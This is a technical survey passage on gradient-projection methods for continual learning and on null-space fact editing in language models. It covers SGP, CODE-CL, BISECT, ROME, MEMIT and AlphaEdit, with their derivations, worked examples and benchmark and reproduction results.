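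These tests favoured OWM in one respect, because the feature network was already trained and the activations entering the protected layer therefore stayed the same. When Saha and colleagues trained all the layers of a network from scratch on ten CIFAR-100 tasks for their GPM paper, OWM reached only 50.94% accuracy and lost 30 points on earlier tasks. Shen and colleagues attribute OWM's remaining forgetting to approximations in computing the protected subspace. The batch mean may be one of these, since averaging cancels components that are positive in some examples and negative in others, making those directions look weaker than they are. Shen and colleagues also point out that OWM never trains on classes from different tasks together, so it has little chance to learn to tell them apart. They address this by generating and replaying artificial features of old classes.

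Zeng and colleagues measure a layer's remaining capacity by the rank of P. If a network runs out of capacity, they suggest adding layers or increasing a. Increasing a gives the network more room to learn but allows more leakage.

*Orthogonal Weight Modification Enhances Learning Scalability and Convergence Efficiency without Gradient Backpropagation* (2026), a recent descendant, omits the constant. It groups retained activations into clusters and builds A from a small number of cluster centres. With so few columns, AᵀA normally has an inverse, so P is an exact projector. The method trains a network by randomly perturbing its units instead of using backpropagation, and the projector removes some of the resulting noise from the gradient estimates.

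### Scaled Gradient Projection

The hard cutoffs used in 2021 kept forgetting low but made new tasks harder to learn. In *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2022) derived two theorems under which a larger null space helps the new task but harms the old ones. They replaced the requirement DX = 0 with an upper limit on the size of DX, and lowered the limit as the number of old tasks grew.

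Saha and Roy (2023), in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, instead changed how much of each step to remove. Their method, Scaled Gradient Projection (SGP), finds and stores directions exactly as GPM does, with the same energy cutoff. It then gives each stored direction the protection weight

w = (c + 1)s/(cs + s_max),

where s is the direction's singular value, s_max is the largest singular value for that task, and c is a constant that the developer chooses. The strongest direction always gets a weight of 1. With c = 0, the other weights are simply proportional to their singular values. As c grows, the terms with c dominate both the numerator and the denominator, and the fraction approaches cs/cs = 1 for every stored direction, which is GPM. The table shows how quickly this happens:

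| Singular value relative to the largest | c = 1 | c = 10 | c = 25 | c = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.91 |

Directions below the energy cutoff still have no protection. This hardly matters when c is small, because the weakest stored directions have small weights anyway. When c is large, the weight drops from near 1 to 0 at the cutoff, as it does in GPM.

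From the second task on, SGP also has to update the weights of directions that it has already stored:

1. For each stored direction, compute the new task's energy along it and take the square root, which serves as the direction's singular value for this task.
2. Find any new directions that GPM's energy rule requires, along with their singular values.
3. Convert all of these values into weights with the formula above.
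4. Add each stored direction's new weight to its previous one, and cap the sum at 1. A newly stored direction keeps the weight from step 3.

A direction with a weight of 0.3 after the first task and 0.5 for the second therefore ends up at 0.8. Weights can only rise, so SGP becomes more like GPM over time. Protection also builds up faster in SGP than in a conceptor. Two tasks with weights of 0.5 give full protection in SGP, compared with 0.67 under the conceptor OR operation. Even so, after 20 tasks on miniImageNet, SGP had fully protected only about 18% of the stored directions in the last layer before the classifier. On a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks of related classes, it had fully protected about 37% in the corresponding layer.

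Saha and Roy compared SGP with GPM in networks that were told which task each image came from:

| Test | GPM accuracy | SGP accuracy | SGP backward transfer | SGP's lead just after learning a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 72.48% | 76.05% | about −1 | about 5 points |
| miniImageNet, 20 tasks | 60.41% | 62.83% | −1.5 | about 4 points |
| CIFAR-100 with related classes, 20 tasks | 57.72% | 59.05% | −1.5 | about 2 points |

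SGP learned each new task better than GPM but forgot slightly more, mostly on the earliest tasks. The gain in learning was larger than the extra forgetting in all three tests. Computing the scaling weights added at most 17% to GPM's training time and 0.1% to its memory.

The Atari experiments tested the same trade-off in reinforcement learning. An agent learned six games in turn, including *Boxing*, *River Raid* and *Space Invaders*, playing each for ten million steps. Saha and Roy scaled each game's reward to between 0 and 1 and summed the scores on all the games learned so far. Over the whole sequence, SGP accumulated 12% more reward than GPM. GPM fell furthest behind on the fifth game, when earlier games had taken up much of the space.

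With both methods, the network forgot earlier Atari games until Saha and Roy projected the Adam optimiser's output instead of the gradient, as Wang and colleagues do in Adam-NSCL. Pham and colleagues don't need this step because, whichever optimiser they use, it can only adjust a matrix that multiplies the free directions.

### What the comparison with GPM isolates

SGP and GPM use the same directions and cutoffs, so comparing them is close to a direct test of partial against full protection. The CIFAR-100 result is the weakest evidence of the three. Saha and Roy trained SGP with a learning rate of 0.05 but took GPM's score from the 2021 paper, which used 0.01, so some of SGP's 3.6-point gain may come from the higher learning rate. The learning rates match in the other two tests, where the gains were 2.4 and 1.3 points.

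Experiments that varied only c give better evidence. On miniImageNet, accuracy was highest at c = 1 and moved towards GPM's as c increased. On the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, it was highest with c between 5 and 10. So partial weights improved accuracy in these networks, but the best amount of protection differed between datasets.

The experiments don't show that the weights need to follow the singular values, because Saha and Roy did not test giving every stored direction the same partial weight, which might do as well. *SLE-FNO* (2026), which applies continual learning to networks that model physical systems, includes a projection baseline of this kind, with a single coefficient that controls how much of the gradient it removes along all the stored directions. Storing fewer directions would probably not give the same benefit as SGP, because GPM did better on CIFAR-100 with a stricter cutoff than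 with a looser one.

### CODE-CL

*CODE-CL* (Apolinario, Choudhary and Roy, 2024) applies conceptors to deeper networks. It replaces each gradient G with G(I − C) and merges each finished task into C with OR, as He and Jaeger did. It also lets a new task reuse directions that old tasks need.

Before training on a task, CODE-CL computes a conceptor for the new task's activations and combines it with C using AND. If the quota of the result is more than half that of C, the tasks overlap heavily in that layer. CODE-CL then takes the K strongest shared directions as the columns of a matrix U and trains the new task with the weights

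W + WUMUᵀ,

where M is a small K × K matrix that belongs to this task alone. Changing M changes how the new task uses the shared directions. Earlier tasks have their own versions of M, or none, so they are unaffected. The price is that the program must store U and M for every task and must know which task an input belongs to.

Apolinario and colleagues also reran GPM and SGP from their published code. The third test in their table is the sequence of five separate datasets from the GPM paper:

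| Method | CIFAR-100: accuracy (backward transfer) | miniImageNet: accuracy (backward transfer) | Five datasets: accuracy (backward transfer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 72.06% (−0.2) | 66.26% (−0.9) | 90.70% (−1.0) |
| SGP | 75.69% (−1.4) | 68.50% (−2.0) | 90.42% (−1.61) |
| CODE-CL | 77.21% (−1.1) | 71.16% (−1.1) | 93.51% (−0.11) |

The reruns support SGP's advantage on CIFAR-100, although the published code may preserve the difference in learning rates. On miniImageNet, SGP's lead of 2.2 points is about as large as the variation between its own runs. On the five datasets, SGP did slightly worse than GPM because its 0.33-point advantage in learning new tasks was too small to make up for its extra forgetting.

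CODE-CL was the most accurate of the three on every test, but the soft mask accounts for only part of its lead. With K = 0, which switches off the reuse of shared directions, it scored 91.67% on the five datasets with a backward transfer of −1.36 points. It was about one point more accurate than GPM but forgot slightly more. Setting K to 80 raised accuracy to 93.32% and improved backward transfer to −0.25 points, so most of the gain on this test came from the extra matrices.

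As expected, forgetting fell as the aperture rose. On the five datasets, raising it from 4 to 16 improved backward transfer from −0.25 to −0.04 points, while accuracy stayed between 93.3% and 93.5%. Accuracy peaked at an aperture of 6 on CIFAR-100 and 16 on miniImageNet so, as with SGP's c, no single setting suited every dataset.

### Partial and full protection in 2026

Recent work on pretrained networks has given a clearer account of what full protection costs. Saliencro, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *BISECT*, study methods that choose a few input directions before each task, freeze them, and train only a matrix that maps those directions to outputs. They proved that the gradient reaching this matrix is at most

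‖gradient at the layer's output‖ × √(the new task's energy along the chosen directions).

If the new task, like the old ones, has almost no energy in the chosen directions, the matrix receives almost no training signal. In a pretrained image model, Saliencro and colleagues found that the weakest 30% of the old tasks' directions held only 5.5% of a new task's energy, while the strongest 35% held more than 80%. This hurt performance on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they mislead image classifiers. After ten tasks, a method confined to the approximate null space scored 49.35%, compared with 52.96% for training with no protection.

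BISECT divides directions into two groups. The first contains the strongest directions in the old and new data combined. The second contains directions with a high ratio of new energy to old energy, after removing any overlap with the first group. The network trains freely along both. When the task ends, BISECT keeps the second group's part of the edit in full and scales down the first group's part, one direction at a time.

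Let e_old and e_new be the old and new tasks' energies along a shared direction. Keeping a fraction f of the edit causes leakage proportional to f²e_old and costs the new task an error proportional to (1 − f)²e_new. The sum is smallest when

f = e_new/(e_old + e_new),

so the protection weight is e_old/(e_old + e_new). If the old tasks have nine times as much energy along a direction as the new one, BISECT keeps a tenth of the edit there. This is the conceptor's formula with the new task's energy in place of a constant, so there is no aperture to tune for these directions. Because BISECT scales the finished edit once, the fraction that survives is also exact, whereas SGP's weights only slow down each training step.

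Across eight test settings, BISECT was more accurate than the other methods that add small trainable parts to the same pretrained model. But on CIFAR-100 and a dataset of bird species, a method that freezes the whole model and fits only a new classifier was more accurate than BISECT.

*Muon-OGD* (2026) still uses a hard constraint for continual learning in language models, but a narrower one than GPM's. It takes the strongest input and output directions of a pretrained model or task and forbids only the part of an edit that maps those input directions to those output directions. An edit can still act on a strong input direction if its effect falls outside the strong output directions.

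## From MEMIT to AlphaEdit: editing facts in the null space of stored keys

Fact editing changes individual facts in a language model without retraining it. A fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). An edit should replace the object and leave everything else the model has learned unchanged. The fact-editing methods ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit calculate the weight edit with a formula, whereas continual-learning methods build it up over thousands of training steps.

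### Feed-forward blocks as key-value stores

Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. The feed-forward block contains two weight matrices. The first expands the token's vector, typically to four times its length, and a nonlinear function then weakens or removes some of the numbers in it. The second matrix converts the result back to the original length, and the model adds it to its running representation of the token.

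*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) compares this block to a memory with keys and values. In this account, each hidden unit between the two matrices has a key that responds to some pattern in the text and a value, a column of the second matrix, that makes certain next words more likely. The block's output is the sum of these columns, each weighted by how strongly its unit responds. Interpretability work such as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still builds on this account.

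In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) also use the words "key" and "value", but for whole vectors instead of single units. The key k is the activation that enters the block's second matrix, W, and the value is the block's output, v = Wk. W maps the key for "Space Needle" to a value that helps the model predict "Seattle". To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they change W so that the same key produces a different value.

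### Finding where to edit

Meng and colleagues chose which blocks to edit with a procedure called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on a factual prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and record its internal activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, so that the correct answer becomes less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one recorded activation, and measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns.

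Meng et al. traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) completed correctly. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring a single vector to its noise-free value, in layer 15 at the last token of the name, raised the probability by 8.7 points. Restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring feed-forward blocks at that token raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. The researchers concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

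This pattern has exceptions, such as "Windows Media Player", where the decisive token was "Windows". *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between causal tracing results and editing results, so tracing is an imperfect guide to the best layer to edit. The formulas below apply to whichever layer a developer picks.

### ROME: inserting one fact exactly

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues introduced in the same work, edits one block in three steps. It first computes the key k, which is the activation at the end of the subject's name. This activation depends on the words before it, so ROME averages it over several texts that begin with different random words. ROME then finds the new value v by using gradient descent to adjust the block's output, with the weights fixed, until the model predicts the new object. An extra loss term keeps the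 model's completions of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the subject remains the same sort of thing.

The third step computes the edit. Let K₀ be a matrix whose columns are the preserved keys, and let r = v − Wk be the change the edit should make to the block's output for the new key. ROME minimises ‖DK₀‖², the squared leakage, on the condition that Dk = r. The solution is

D = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), where C = K₀K₀ᵀ.

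Multiplying D by k gives r, so the new key produces exactly the value v. The matrix C⁻¹ divides the key's component along each direction by that direction's energy. ROME's edit therefore already acts mostly through the approximate null space, where the preserved keys are weak, but it never excludes the other directions.

Nobody has a list of everything a model has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of 100,000 keys. They run randomly chosen Wikipedia articles through the model and collect the key of every token, from subject names to ordinary words such as "the". The sample therefore represents general text rather than a catalogue of facts.

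### Measuring an edit

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements for a model to adopt. One record moves Acolman Municipality from Mexico to Poland. Because the model initially considers such statements unlikely, it can't pass the test with knowledge it already had. The main measures are:

- **Efficacy** is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, on the prompt used for editing.
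- **Generalisation** is the same share on rephrased prompts.
- **Specificity** is the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects on which the model still prefers the correct object to the new one. After the Acolman edit, for example, Guadalajara should still be in Mexico.
- **Fluency** measures the variety of two- and three-word sequences in generated text. It falls when the model repeats itself.
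- **Consistency** compares text that the model writes about the subject with Wikipedia text that fits the new object.

The first three compare only two possible answers, so a model that ranked them at random would score about 50% on each.

ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is an older question-answering dataset. Its efficacy score is stricter because the new answer must be the model's top prediction. Its specificity score is the model's accuracy on an unrelated question, such as one about the Sahara desert. Meng and colleagues found this score insensitive to damage because an edit is most likely to affect closely related subjects.

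After a single CounterFact edit to GPT-2 XL, ROME averaged 100% on efficacy, 96.4% on generalisation and 75.4% on specificity, compared with 78.1% specificity for the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% efficacy, but its specificity was 40.4%.

### MEMIT: many facts and a penalty

ROME edits one fact at a time, so editing many facts means repeating the procedure. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, tried this on the six-billion-parameter GPT-J and found that performance had begun to deteriorate by the 32nd edit. After 10,000 edits, ROME scored between 50.2% and 50.4% on all three main measures, about what random ranking would give.

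Their own method, MEMIT, inserts a batch of facts together. Stack the new keys as the columns of K₁ and the wanted values as the columns of V₁, and let R = V₁ − WK₁ be the wanted changes. MEMIT minimises

‖DK₁ − R‖² + ‖DK₀‖².

The first term is the error on the new facts and the second is the leakage. Meng and colleagues write the objective in terms of W and the stored values, but they assume that W already fits the old keys as well as any matrix could, which makes the two forms equivalent. Setting the derivative to zero gives

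(DK₁ − R)K₁ᵀ + DK₀K₀ᵀ = 0.

Collecting the terms with D on one side and multiplying by an inverse gives the MEMIT edit:

D = RK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

Meng and colleagues estimate K₀K₀ᵀ as λ times the average of kkᵀ over the Wikipedia sample. They set λ = 15,000 for GPT-J, which gives the old keys together the weight of 15,000 average keys and each new key a weight of one.

The main difference from ROME, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, is that ROME requires the new key to produce the new value exactly, while MEMIT only minimises the error. MEMIT can therefore trade accuracy on a new fact for less leakage on old ones. For a single new key k, the edit achieves the fraction

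s/(1 + s), where s = kᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹k,

of the wanted change. Doubling λ halves s. If s is 1, the edit achieves half of the change, and doubling λ reduces this to a third. Making λ very small brings the fraction close to 1 but leaves the old facts almost unprotected.

Meng and colleagues observed this trade-off when they varied λ. Larger values raised specificity and fluency but lowered efficacy and generalisation, and the combined score was best when λ was around 10,000. A partial change can still pass the efficacy test, which only requires the new object to be more probable than the old one.

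MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. On GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8:

1. For each new fact, use gradient descent to find the vector that the model would need at layer 8, at the end of the subject's name, to predict the new object.
2. Starting with layer 3, measure the gap between that vector and the current one, and divide it by the number of layers left to edit.
3. Edit the layer to supply this share. Run the model again, because the edit has changed the activations that enter later layers, and move up to the next one.

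The first layer closes a sixth of the gap, the second a fifth of what remains, and so on. Editing more layers improved efficacy, generalisation and specificity.

When Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 CounterFact edits into GPT-J in one batch, efficacy was 98.9%, and specificity fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. Sequential edits are harder. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to insert up to 2,000 facts into GPT-J one at a time, and specificity declined throughout.

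### AlphaEdit's derivation

Fang and colleagues argue that MEMIT damages models because it has to balance old facts against new ones. Their method, AlphaEdit, restricts the edit to directions in which the preserved keys have almost no component, so it no longer has to balance the two. The International Conference on Learning Representations named the paper one of its three Outstanding Papers (ICLR, 2025).

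The derivation starts from MEMIT's objective:

1. Collect 100,000 keys from Wikipedia and compute K₀K₀ᵀ.
2. Decompose this matrix into eigenvectors and eigenvalues, as in Adam-NSCL.
3. Discard the eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 10⁻². Stack the rest as the columns of a matrix Û and form the projector P = ÛÛᵀ. This is the same projector as I − UUᵀ, with U holding the discarded directions.
4. Replace D with DP throughout the objective.
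5. Drop the preservation term, which is now ‖DPK₀‖². It would be exactly zero if the discarded eigenvectors held all the energy.
6. Add ‖DP‖², which limits the size of the edit.
7. Add ‖DPKₚ‖², where the columns of Kₚ are the keys of facts from earlier edits. This limits the change to those facts.

The new objective is

‖DPK₁ − R‖² + ‖DP‖² + ‖DPKₚ‖².

Setting its derivative to zero, and using the fact that applying P twice is the same as applying it once, gives

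(DPK₁ − R)K₁ᵀP + DP + DPKₚKₚᵀP = 0.

Moving RK₁ᵀP to the other side and factoring out DP gives

DP(K₁K₁ᵀP + KₚKₚᵀP + I) = RK₁ᵀP.

Multiplying by the inverse of the bracket on the right then yields the edit. Fang and colleagues set it beside a version of MEMIT for sequential editing, which also has a term for earlier edits:

| Method | Edit added to W |
|---|---|
| MEMIT | RK₁ᵀ(KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹ |
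| AlphaEdit | RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹ |

AlphaEdit's formula has the projector P in three places and replaces K₀K₀ᵀ with the identity matrix I, which guarantees that the inverse exists. The other two terms in the bracket add up to a product of two positive semidefinite matrices. This product has no negative eigenvalues, so adding I makes every eigenvalue at least 1.

P does not depend on the new facts, so AlphaEdit computes it once and reuses it for every batch. On Llama 3, a batch of 100 CounterFact edits took 223.24 seconds with AlphaEdit and 222.51 with MEMIT.

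AlphaEdit protects facts from earlier edits less strongly than the original knowledge. Gradient Projection Memory adds each finished task's directions to the protected subspace, but AlphaEdit keeps P fixed and only penalises changes to earlier edits. It therefore uses hard truncation for the Wikipedia keys and a MEMIT-style trade-off for facts inserted later.

Fang and colleagues describe K₀ as encoding 100,000 subject–relation–object triples and cite the MEMIT paper for this, but MEMIT's sampling follows ROME's, which takes keys from all the tokens in a text. If AlphaEdit uses the same sample, its projector protects the block's responses to general Wikipedia text, and it protects a particular fact only to the extent that the fact's key lies in the protected directions.

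The effect of the 10⁻² cutoff also depends on scale. Averaging kkᵀ over 100,000 keys instead of summing it makes every eigenvalue 100,000 times smaller, so the same cutoff leaves many more directions free. Liu and colleagues give the cutoff as 0.02 in their BetaEdit paper.

### How much of an edit gets through

Suppose a layer's keys have three dimensions and only the third is free. The new fact has the key k = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1, and there are no earlier edits. Projection leaves Pk = (0, 0, 0.8), with a squared length of 0.64. For a single key, AlphaEdit's formula simplifies to

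DP = r(Pk)ᵀ/(1 + ‖Pk‖²) = r × (0, 0, 0.8)/1.64.

Multiplying this by k gives 0.64/(0.64 + 1) of r, so the edit achieves 39% of the wanted change. The 1 in the denominator is the ridge weight, the coefficient of the size term ‖DP‖². Without projection, the edit would achieve 50% at the same ridge weight.

Real keys need not have length 1, and longer keys reduce the effect of the size term. The table gives the fraction of the wanted change for several directions, first with keys of length 1 and then with keys ten times as long:

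| Direction of the key | Fraction achieved, length 1 | Fraction achieved, length 10 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 50% | 99% |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 39% | 98% |
| (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 26% | 97% |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0% | 0% |

The last key lies wholly inside the protected subspace, so AlphaEdit cannot edit that fact, whatever the key's length or the ridge weight. For the other keys, a smaller ridge weight allows more of the change but requires a larger edit. Liu and colleagues use a ridge weight of 10, which they attribute to AlphaEdit. With that weight, the edit for (0.6, 0, 0.8) achieves only 6% of the change.

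Like MEMIT, AlphaEdit edits several layers. The program measures the remaining gap before editing each one, so later layers can make up part of an earlier shortfall. If each of five layers achieved 39% of its share, and the edits had no other effects on later layers, together they would close about 64% of the original gap.

The same example helps compare AlphaEdit's hard truncation with MEMIT's penalty. MEMIT's penalty is the leakage, so it is larger for edits along directions with more energy. AlphaEdit instead forbids directions whose energy is above the cutoff and penalizes all the others equally.

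Suppose the third direction has an energy of 1, so that both methods penalize its use equally. If the first direction has an energy of 100, MEMIT's edit is r × (0.004, 0, 0.487), almost identical to AlphaEdit's r × (0, 0, 0.488), and both achieve 39% of the change. If the first direction has an energy of 1, MEMIT's edit becomes r × (0.3, 0, 0.4) and achieves 50%. So the two methods treat directions of very high energy in nearly the same way. They differ most in directions of moderate energy, which MEMIT uses in part and AlphaEdit excludes if their energy is above its cutoff.

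### Results after 2,000 edits

In the main experiment, which Ananth K S and Hariharan (2026) set out to reproduce in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Fang and colleagues applied 2,000 edits in batches of 100. Besides ROME and MEMIT, they compared AlphaEdit with methods such as RECT, which sets the smaller entries of each edit to zero. The results for Llama 3, a model with eight billion parameters, were:

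| Method | CounterFact: efficacy | CounterFact: generalisation | CounterFact: specificity | ZsRE: efficacy | ZsRE: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.85% | 10.58% | 89.48% | 36.99% | 31.89% |
| Fine-tuning | 83.33% | 67.79% | 46.63% | 30.48% | 15.49% |
| ROME | 64.40% | 61.42% | 49.44% | 2.01% | 0.69% |
| MEMIT | 65.65% | 64.65% | 51.56% | 34.62% | 18.49% |
| RECT | 66.05% | 63.62% | 61.41% | 86.05% | 31.67% |
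| AlphaEdit | 98.90% | 94.22% | 67.88% | 94.47% | 32.55% |

MEMIT's CounterFact scores on Llama 3 are not far above the 50% expected from random ranking, which suggests that the edits badly damaged the model. The fluency scores support this, falling from 635 before editing to 437 with MEMIT but only to 622 with AlphaEdit.

AlphaEdit's lead in efficacy was much smaller on the two older models, GPT-J (99.75% against MEMIT's 98.55%) and GPT-2 XL (99.50% against 94.70%). The very large gain on Llama 3 is therefore due in large part to MEMIT's poor performance on that model. AlphaEdit's results were also weaker on some models. Its efficacy was only 70.79% on phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, although it still did better there than MEMIT and RECT.

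In one example of the difference in fluency, Fang and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place Lower Assam in Romania, then had it continue a sentence about how to get there. The model edited with MEMIT produced broken phrases about seas and islands. With AlphaEdit, it wrote readable directions that referred to Romania, but it called Bari, an Italian city, the Romanian capital.

To test general abilities, Fang and colleagues tracked Llama 3's scores on six tasks as the number of edits grew. In five of them, the model classifies short texts, for example by judging whether a film review is positive, a sentence is grammatical or one statement follows from another. The sixth is MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Scores stayed near their original level through 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, but were approaching zero after 2,000 with the other methods. This is strong evidence that AlphaEdit preserved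 basic language ability much better than the other methods did, but the tasks require little extended writing or reasoning.

Fang and colleagues also recorded internal activations for 1,000 factual prompts before and after the 2,000 edits and reduced them to two dimensions for plotting. AlphaEdit left their distribution almost unchanged, whereas the other methods shifted it considerably.

These comparisons do not show how much of the improvement comes from projection alone, because AlphaEdit also has its own size term. Fang and colleagues tested projection more directly by adding only that step to MEMIT, RECT and another method called PRUNE. On average, this improved editing performance by 28.24% and general ability by 42.65%.

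Successful edits rarely carried over to conclusions that depend on them. MQuAKE tests this with questions that combine an edited fact with other facts. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit scored 5.03, or 9.14 when the model reasoned step by step, compared with 3.35 and 6.13 for MEMIT. Before testing on recent facts from Wikipedia, Fang and colleagues removed examples with unusually large activations, because forcing those edits could make the model unstable. AlphaEdit succeeded on 96.10% of the remaining edits.

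### Why specificity still fell

AlphaEdit's guarantee would suggest that unrelated facts stay exactly as they were, but specificity fell on all three models:

| Model | Before editing | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 89.48% | 51.56% | 67.88% |
| GPT-J | 83.11% | 63.64% | 75.48% |
| GPT-2 XL | 78.53% | 60.50% | 66.39% |

On Llama 3, the loss was 21.6 points. The ZsRE specificity score barely changed, but that test uses unrelated questions. CounterFact's neighbours share a relation and an object with the edited subject, and Meng and colleagues chose them because their internal representations are likely to be similar to the subject's.

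A neighbour's key may extend into the directions that AlphaEdit treats as free. In the three-dimensional example, suppose a neighbour has the key x = (0.8, 0, 0.6), which the Wikipedia sample did not represent well. The edit for (0.6, 0, 0.8) changes the neighbour's output by

(0.8 × 0.6)/1.64 = 0.29

times r. The target's own output changes by 0.39 times r, so the neighbour receives three quarters of the same shift.

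Editing several layers may add to the problem. AlphaEdit edits layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3, and it computes the projectors for the later layers from keys collected before the earlier layers changed.

Some of the loss seems hard to avoid. GRACE stores edits in a separate lookup table and leaves the original weights alone, yet its specificity on Llama 3 was 72.23%, only about four points higher than AlphaEdit's. Its generalisation was 50.14%, compared with 94.22% for AlphaEdit, so it mostly failed to apply the new facts to rephrased prompts.

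Specificity also depends on the size of the Wikipedia sample used to compute K₀. When Fang and colleagues used only a tenth of the data, specificity on Llama 3 fell from 67.88% to 56.12%, while efficacy fell only from 98.90% to 95.21%. With half the data, specificity was 63.51%. Specificity was still rising slowly as the sample approached full size, so a larger or better-targeted sample might protect neighbouring facts better.

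## AlphaEdit over thousands of edits: reproduction, leakage and BetaEdit

AlphaEdit computes its projector once, so every edit is restricted to the same directions. These directions form only an approximate null space, so protected inputs may be affected as edits accumulate. Fang and colleagues tested at most 3,000 edits. Later experiments have applied 10,000 or more, and in most of them AlphaEdit eventually damages the model. When this happens depends on the model and on the number of facts in each batch.

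### Reproducing the results at 2,000 edits

In June 2026, Ananth K S and Hariharan reran AlphaEdit with its original code, changing only what they needed to make the software run. They applied 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100 to the same three models. The main scores matched closely:

| Model | Efficacy: original | Efficacy: rerun | Generalisation: original | Generalisation: rerun | Specificity: original | Specificity: rerun |
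|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 98.90% | 99.25% | 94.22% | 93.40% | 67.88% | 68.96% |
| GPT-J | 99.75% | 99.80% | 96.38% | 96.05% | 75.48% | 75.70% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.50% | 99.50% | 93.95% | 94.60% | 66.39% | 66.05% |

On ZsRE, the largest difference was about two points. The study did not rerun MEMIT or the other methods, so it confirms AlphaEdit's scores but not its lead over those methods.

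The rerun did not reproduce the original paper's text-quality scores. For the edited Llama 3, fluency was 569 compared with 622 in the original paper, and consistency was 3.44 compared with 32.40. Consistency was also far lower for GPT-J (15.44 against 42.08) and GPT-2 XL (2.57 against 39.38). Much of this gap is unrelated to editing. Before any edit, Llama 3 scored only 3.55 on consistency in the rerun, while Fang and colleagues reported 24.14.

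Ananth K S and Hariharan suspect a fault in the released code's text-generation function, which handles prompts in batches and starts from the length of the shortest one. This may misalign the stored intermediate results for longer prompts. When they switched to a standard function and ran the prompts one at a time, the unedited models' consistency moved closer to the published values. But the edited models still scored poorly and wrote incoherent text. The study could not tell whether another fault remains in the code or editing harms the models' writing in a way that efficacy, generalisation and specificity do not detect.

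### Newer models

The study also applied 2,000 edits to five models that the original paper had not covered:

| Model | CounterFact efficacy: before | CounterFact efficacy: after | CounterFact specificity: before | CounterFact specificity: after | ZsRE efficacy: before | ZsRE efficacy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.65% | 99.80% | 84.01% | 79.97% | 40.93% | 96.81% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.20% | 97.45% | 87.14% | 66.46% | 32.66% | 92.88% |
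| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.25% | 91.70% | 85.12% | 59.97% | 29.85% | 88.04% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 46.35% | 48.85% | 54.46% | 49.70% | 2.15% | 0.00% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 12.80% | 45.25% | 86.08% | 55.24% | 10.85% | 0.43% |

Qwen2.5 gave the best result of any model in the study, losing only four points of specificity. Phi-3 and Gemma-2 failed to learn the new facts.

The Phi-3 result is weak evidence about AlphaEdit, because the model ranked true and false objects almost at random even before the first edit. An unedited model should strongly prefer the true object. Given "The capital of France is", Phi-3 assigned "Berlin" a slightly higher probability than "Paris", and both were below 0.02%. Yet it wrote fluent, accurate text from other prompts. Ananth K S and Hariharan suggest that bare factual prompts may not suit a model trained to follow instructions.

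They also point out that Phi-3 fuses several weight matrices into one, which might have caused the editing procedure to target the wrong layer or token. That explanation is less convincing, because multiplying by the fused matrix gives the same numbers as multiplying by each part, and the matrix that AlphaEdit edits is still separate in Phi-3.

For Gemma-2, the team found and fixed an error in how the test code handled the model's tokens. The unedited model then gave "Paris" a probability of 20% and "Berlin" about 0.01%, so its failure after editing looks genuine. The team attributes this failure to a normalisation step. Gemma-2 divides the output of each feed-forward block by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned constant before adding the result to the running representation of the token.

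This could spoil the calculation of a new fact, because AlphaEdit assumes that whatever the edit adds to the block's output reaches the running representation unchanged. Suppose the output is (3, 4) and the edit adds (3, 0), making it (6, 4). Ignoring the learned constants, normalisation turns (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13) and (6, 4) into (1.18, 0.78), so the running representation changes by (0.33, −0.35) instead of (3, 0).

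The study also suggests that the protection of existing knowledge may break down. This cannot happen for an exactly protected input, because if Dx = 0, the block's output is the same before normalisation and therefore also after it. Normalisation affects protection only if there is already some leakage, which it magnifies when the block's output is small.

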